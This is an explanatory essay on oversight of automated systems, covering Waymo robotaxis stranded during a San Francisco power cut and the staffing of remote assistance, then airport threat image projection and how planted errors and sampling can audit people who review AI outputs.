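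A few badly placed cars were enough to disrupt the emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stopped Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third before other crews could get in. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers the figure of 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

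Waymo had a hotline for emergency services, but it failed at the same time as the cars. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. During an emergency the previous June, dispatchers had made five calls without an effective response, and it had taken a text from the mayor to get one, so the power cut was not the only reason for the failure.

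Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the disruption an "operational management failure", apparently as opposed to a software failure in the cars. This seems right about the individual car, since it is reasonable for one car to ask for confirmation at a confusing junction. Waymo's mistake was to let hundreds of cars do this without enough people to answer.

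### What happens when every car asks

The following numbers are invented because Waymo keeps its own confidential. Suppose a company runs 800 cars in a city and has ten remote staff on duty, each of whom takes one minute to handle a request. A car normally sends one request for help every two hours. During a power cut, it also sends requests at many dark traffic lights, which raises its total to three per hour of driving.

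| | Normal evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour if no car had to wait | 400 | 2,400 |
| Minutes per request | 1 | 1 |
| Staff on duty | 10 | 10 |
| Requests they can answer per hour | 600 | 600 |
| Average wait | About 3 seconds | About an hour |
| Cars standing still at any moment | About 7 | About 600 |

On a normal evening the company looks well staffed. If the cars' requests are independent, the hourly total usually varies by only about 20 in either direction, and an hour with 600 requests would almost never happen. A manager could study years of such evenings and reasonably conclude that ten people are plenty.

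In the power cut, the requests have a common cause. The queue does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting cannot ask anything else. With *N* cars, staff who answer *X* requests a minute, and *Z* minutes of driving between one request and the next, the average wait *W* settles at

*W = N/X − Z*.

Here each car gets an answer every 800/10 = 80 minutes. It drives for 20 of those minutes and waits for the other 60, so three quarters of the fleet is stopped at any moment. The jam also forms quickly, with about 240 cars waiting after ten minutes. The next car to ask will wait about 24 minutes.

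To keep up, the company would need at least 40 staff, four times as many as on a normal evening. It could instead reduce the number of requests, but to get below 600 an hour it would have to eliminate more than 90% of those about dark traffic lights. Or it could take 600 cars off the road, preferably before they get stuck at junctions.

This problem can get worse as the cars improve. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less and less often per mile, and that staffing will change accordingly. If ordinary requests in the example halve, five people can handle a normal evening, but with that staffing about 690 of the 800 cars will stand still in the next power cut. A company therefore has to staff for the worst event it intends to handle, or have a way to reduce demand within minutes.

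According to a comment on the outage published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to go while the one in front is still blocking it. Someone has to see the whole street and decide which car to release first.

### Fewer questions, or fewer cars

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars the context they lacked. With that information, a car does not need to send a request at each dark light, Waymo told city supervisors (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company said at the same hearing that it forecasts demand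 and can add staff to match it.

Marking the region removes human confirmation when street conditions are most unusual. This is probably still the right choice, because a confirmation that takes half an hour protects nobody and blocks the road. To judge how useful the check was, outsiders would need to know how often staff told a car not to cross, but Waymo's filing gives neither that figure nor the total number of requests.

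Forecasts are also better at predicting routine peaks in demand, such as a busy Saturday, than sudden events such as an earthquake. As a more general safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if the staff are overloaded. This works whatever the cause of the overload, as long as the company acts while the cars can still reach a parking space. In San Francisco, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides.

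### Where a stopped car is safe

Suspending rides did not clear the streets. The cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the affected area, so the city received most of its reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo's depots had also had power cuts, which was why it had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm. Anyone halting a fleet needs to have decided beforehand where the cars will go and checked that the same emergency won't close that place.

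The industry calls a safe stop a "minimal risk condition", and Zoox gives an automated pull-over as an example. The EU's AI Act requires a halt in a "safe state" but does not define one. Neither term makes clear whose risk counts. A car stopped at a dark junction protects its passenger from a collision, but it may endanger a patient by delaying an ambulance.

Pulling over isn't always the answer either, as the Cruise crash showed. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not remote staff confirm that one has happened. After most collisions this is sensible, but it makes the outcome depend on whether the car can tell that somebody is underneath it. A usable definition of a safe stop would have to cover at least:

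- the people around the car, including anyone it may have hit;
- the place, which should be clear of traffic lanes, junctions, fire hydrants and emergency routes;
- how long the car may stay there;
- who can move it if the software or the remote staff cannot.

When a driverless car is in their way, San Francisco firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's intercom. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may let a firefighter drive it. Each step takes time away from fighting the fire. SB 1246, a 2026 California bill, proposed time limits for clearing obstructions. In the version described in the Legislature's analysis, a company would have five minutes to move a car that could still drive and 30 minutes if staff or a tow truck had to come, with some exceptions.

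### What California requires now

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and let local officials close areas to driverless cars electronically during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The first rule addresses the 53-minute call, but a company can answer quickly and still take half an hour to move the car. As for the second, the city had already asked companies to avoid the burning building on the night of the power cut, and 21 minutes after its first message a dispatcher was on hold about the car blocking the street.

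The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff and require companies to report immobilized vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026). San Francisco had asked for stricter rules that would have required companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. A joint exercise lasting an afternoon could have revealed the weakness of the hotline.

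The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather in which it operates, without suspending the whole service. On 17 November 2026 it ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones. It then paused freeway driving across the country, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). A halt limited to freeways is easier to make safe than one that strands every car where it is, because the cars can keep working on other streets.

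Two weeks later Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second fault is the opposite of what happened in the power cut, when cars waited too long. It also matters for the next power cut, because police officers direct traffic at dark junctions. If Waymo makes its cars more likely to cross without checking with remote staff, it has to test that they still wait when an officer holds up a hand.

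## Airport baggage screening: testing the people who check

Like Uber's test driver in Tempe, airport security screeners watch for something rare, since hardly any of the bags they X-ray contain a weapon. An airport can't wait for a real bomb to find out which screeners would miss it, so many airports add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images and count how many each screener finds. Other organizations can test the people who review AI outputs in much the same way.

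A screener looks at an image of each bag and decides whether it may contain a gun, a knife, a bomb or another prohibited item. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that many airports allow her 15 seconds per image, and that EU rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. If she suspects something, a colleague opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosives. At some checkpoints, software draws a frame around anything that might be explosive, and she decides whether the alarm is right.

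### Why people miss rare items

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target in an artificial baggage screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect with medical images and road hazards. Real threats are rarer than most laboratories can imitate, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put their share in airport baggage at well below 1% in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

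Psychologists had long known that people overlook rare signals, but the signals in older experiments soon vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on, so someone who misses a target has usually stopped looking too early or failed to recognize it.

There are several explanations, and more than one may be true. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes people becoming more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. They find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and clear empty images faster. Eye-tracking studies also show that they look at fewer objects in each image. Sometimes screeners have pressed "clear" so often that they press it again out of habit, before they have taken in what they see. A button for taking back the last answer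 might help with these habitual responses, but not when the screener never looked at the target.

Part of the reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a blurred shape is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a knife as in a bag without one. If half of all bags contain a knife, the odds are ten to one that a bag with the shape does. If one bag in a hundred contains a knife, the odds are about ten to one that it doesn't. A screener who wants to be right as often as possible should clear that bag, but she should have a different aim, because a missed knife is much worse than an unnecessary search.

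*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that Wolfe and colleagues later found the low-prevalence effect even among trained officers of the US Transportation Security Administration. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies they tried in the laboratory. Having two people search together didn't help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly or adding other targets that appeared often. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. These bursts also led to more false alarms.

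### Planting threats in real bags

Airports use a related method called threat image projection (TIP). In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied it at a European airport, where it works roughly as follows.

1. The airport loads a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats. Each object appears in four of them, from different angles.
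2. A screener logs in with her own user ID. The software picks a few of the passengers' bags at random (2.9% at this airport) and adds a threat to the X-ray image, without telling her.
3. If she suspects a threat, she presses a button, and a message tells her at once whether the software had planted one. If she doesn't respond to a planted threat in time, a message tells her that she missed it.
4. After finding a planted threat, she inspects the image again without it, since the real bag still needs checking. If she pressed the button and the software had planted nothing, a colleague examines the bag.
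5. The system stores every hit and miss. The airport works out her hit rate, often over half a year, and a screener who falls below a threshold has to take more training. Many must also pass a new certification before they return to the screen.

TIP is mandatory in many countries, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). Buser and colleagues describe it as one of several measures that national security programmes in the EU can include, alongside a quota of hand searches. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as in force in January 2020, requires a TIP system to vary the position of the threats, give no hint that one is coming, and keep each screener's results for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs. Only authorized people may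 manage the system, and the national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

The EU keeps some of the details secret. According to an earlier regulation, reproduced by Lexploria, publishing the performance requirements could help people get around security controls. This is sensible, but it also means passengers can't find out how many planted bombs a screener may miss before she has to retrain.

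### A good measure, but perhaps not a remedy

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better with planted images also did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation above the average raised the odds of passing by nearly half, enough to take a screener from finding 79% of the items to about 85%.

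However, the scores overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, so Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% would find 90% of actual threats. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners or time periods.

Even that takes a lot of data. Statisticians call a score reliable to the extent that differences between people's scores reflect real differences in skill and not luck. At a reliability of 0.7, luck accounts for 30% of the variation. The number of test images needed for a reliability of *r* is proportional to

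*r* / (1 − *r*),

so going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener were enough for 0.7, and 0.9 would have taken 357. If a score can send someone to retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. By the last half-year this took 324 images, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. An airport that retrained people on the basis of those scores would have chosen some of them by bad luck.

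The requirement rose because nearly everyone's scores had moved towards the maximum, which made the screeners hard to tell apart. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year. The study had no comparison group working without TIP, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

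TIP may do little to improve detection. At 2.9% of bags, planted threats are still rare, and laboratory studies find that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when half do. The bursts that helped in Wolfe's experiments were much more concentrated. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. TIP may still help by giving screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, but the evidence for using it as a test is stronger.

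### When the software raises too many alarms

Screeners who use software that marks possible explosives may start ignoring its alarms altogether after many false ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect and measure it by compliance, the share of alarms, true or false, that lead the screener to report a threat. The effect is the opposite of the problem in the heart-sound experiment, where doctors trusted a failing AI too much.

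In a 2020 study, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 professional screeners with simulated software of varying quality. How often screeners heeded alarms depended on the share of alarms that were right. With the worst software, which raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags, only 30% of alarms were right, and screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bombs that were hard to see.

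The software was better in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues. It marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on about 7% of the other bags, and 60% of its alarms were correct. The 99 screeners in the analysis found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. They accepted correct alarms far more often than false ones, so they were evidently judging the alarms for themselves. They also found most of the bombs that the software missed. It left 16 of the 64 bombs unmarked, so even a screener who accepted every correct alarm had to find about ten of those 16 without help to reach 90%. But the share of unmarked bombs was the same for every screener, so the experiment can't show whether screeners rely less on software that misses more.

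For some screeners, the software placed false alarms on bags that contained a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image. Their detection rate for knives was about eight percentage points lower than that of screeners whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. The first group may have looked at the framed area, decided correctly that it contained no explosive, and stopped searching. An auditor who checked only how well they handled the alarms would have missed this harm.

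At a real checkpoint, practically every alarm is false. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, software with the same error rates would raise about 93,000 false alarms for each true one. A screener who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right, so she would have far more reason to dismiss them than anyone in the experiments did. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search, regardless of the screener's judgment, while she keeps looking for guns, knives and bombs the software hasn't flagged.

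This takes away her power to override an alarm. I expect some screeners would resent that, but it seems right here, because wrongly dismissing an alarm could lead to the loss of an aircraft and checking a false one takes a colleague only a few minutes. With false alarms on 7% of bags, about 70 extra bags in every thousand would need the second search. Huegli and colleagues think that newer scanners with a rate of 5% or less would make this manageable without more staff.

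### Why an override rate is not enough

The screeners who ignored half of the true alarms overrode the software often, and a manager who looked only at their override rate might have credited them with independent judgment. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer overrides 2% of an AI system's outputs, or 20 in 1,000. Assume that overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a correct one makes it wrong.

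| Wrong outputs before review | Outputs she overrides | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The 20 wrong ones | 0 |
| 100 | 20 of the wrong ones | 80 |
| 20 | 20 correct ones | 40 |

Her override rate is the same in all three rows, but her work is perfect in the first, poor in the second and worse than no check at all in the third. In general, if a share *e* of the outputs is wrong and she overrides a share *o*, the share still wrong afterwards can be anything from the difference between *e* and *o* to their sum. A target for the override rate doesn't help, because she can meet it by overriding outputs at random.

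### Auditing the reviewer

An organization can find out which row describes her by planting errors, as airports do. In the benefits office, the software would occasionally give the caseworker a draft refusal for an invented applicant, with a payout wrongly entered as a wage. Whatever he decided, the system would have to withdraw the letter before it went out and remove the invented record. The office should plant correct drafts too, since a caseworker who objected to everything would find every planted error. The TIP data that Buser and colleagues studied lacked a clear measure of such mistaken objections, because the system recorded false alarms only as totals, mixed with bags that screeners had rejected for other reasons, such as oversized bottles.

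The office also needs a second person to review a random sample of the caseworker's real decisions, including those where he agreed with the AI, and to judge each case before seeing his decision. Suppose he has made 10,000 decisions, with these results.

| Decision | Total | Re-examined | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 200 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Agreement | 9,800 | 300 | 9 | 294 |

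The caseworker caught about 180 errors and let through about 294, so he caught only 38% of them. An auditor who looked only at his overrides might still be impressed, because 90% of them were right. The 38% estimate is rough, because nine errors in a sample of 300 are compatible with a true error rate between about 1.4% and 5.6%. His detection rate could therefore be from 25% to 57%, and the office would need a larger sample before it judged him personally.

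Sampling works well when errors are fairly common. If one output in 10,000 is wrong, the second person would have to re-examine about 10,000 outputs the caseworker agreed with to expect a single error, so planting errors is the only practical test. Where both methods are feasible, each can be used to check the other. If the caseworker finds 80% of the planted errors but the sample suggests he catches 38% of the real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy.

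Finally, the office should record how long he spends on each decision, especially when he agrees. People clear images faster when targets are rare, so if he agrees more and more quickly over an afternoon, that is a reason to check that afternoon's work more closely. It doesn't prove he was careless, since he may have had a run of simple cases. A compulsory minimum time would probably do little good, because slowing people down didn't help in Wolfe's experiments.

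### What planted errors can miss

Reviewers may recognize tests that look artificial. In some TIP images, for example, a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search 600 images from an airport. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but they occurred in only about one image in six. The researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Nearly empty bags and trays distorted the scores far more. When the researchers left those images out, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points, and a terrorist would presumably choose a full bag. An office that plants only crude errors will likewise overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

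Tests can also lead screeners to expect only tests. A screener who has only ever seen planted bombs might find a real one, read the message that the software planted nothing, and conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests with real objects, which also cover hand searches and pat-downs.

Tests take up little of a reviewer's attention if they are few. A caseworker who reviews 40 letters a day at ten minutes each, with 3% of them planted, spends about 12 minutes a day on tests. At that rate, one caseworker needs about 83 working days to see 100 planted errors, while ten caseworkers together need less than two weeks. The office can therefore learn fairly quickly whether its arrangement works, but it should be slower to draw conclusions about one person. The coding study planted only one command per person, which is far too few to judge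 anyone individually.

The most serious limit of planted errors is that they can only test for errors someone has already thought of. A library of known bombs can't show how a screener would respond to a new kind, and in Wolfe's experiments practice with common targets didn't help people find the rare ones. Having a second person recheck random samples of real decisions can reveal unexpected errors, if that person recognizes them. For threats too rare to sample, someone has to keep inventing new tests. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026) requires national authorities to simulate attacks at every airport with more than two million passengers a year, including attacks on cabin baggage screening. It would help if the people who design these attacks had no part in building the image library, since they would otherwise tend to think of the same threats.
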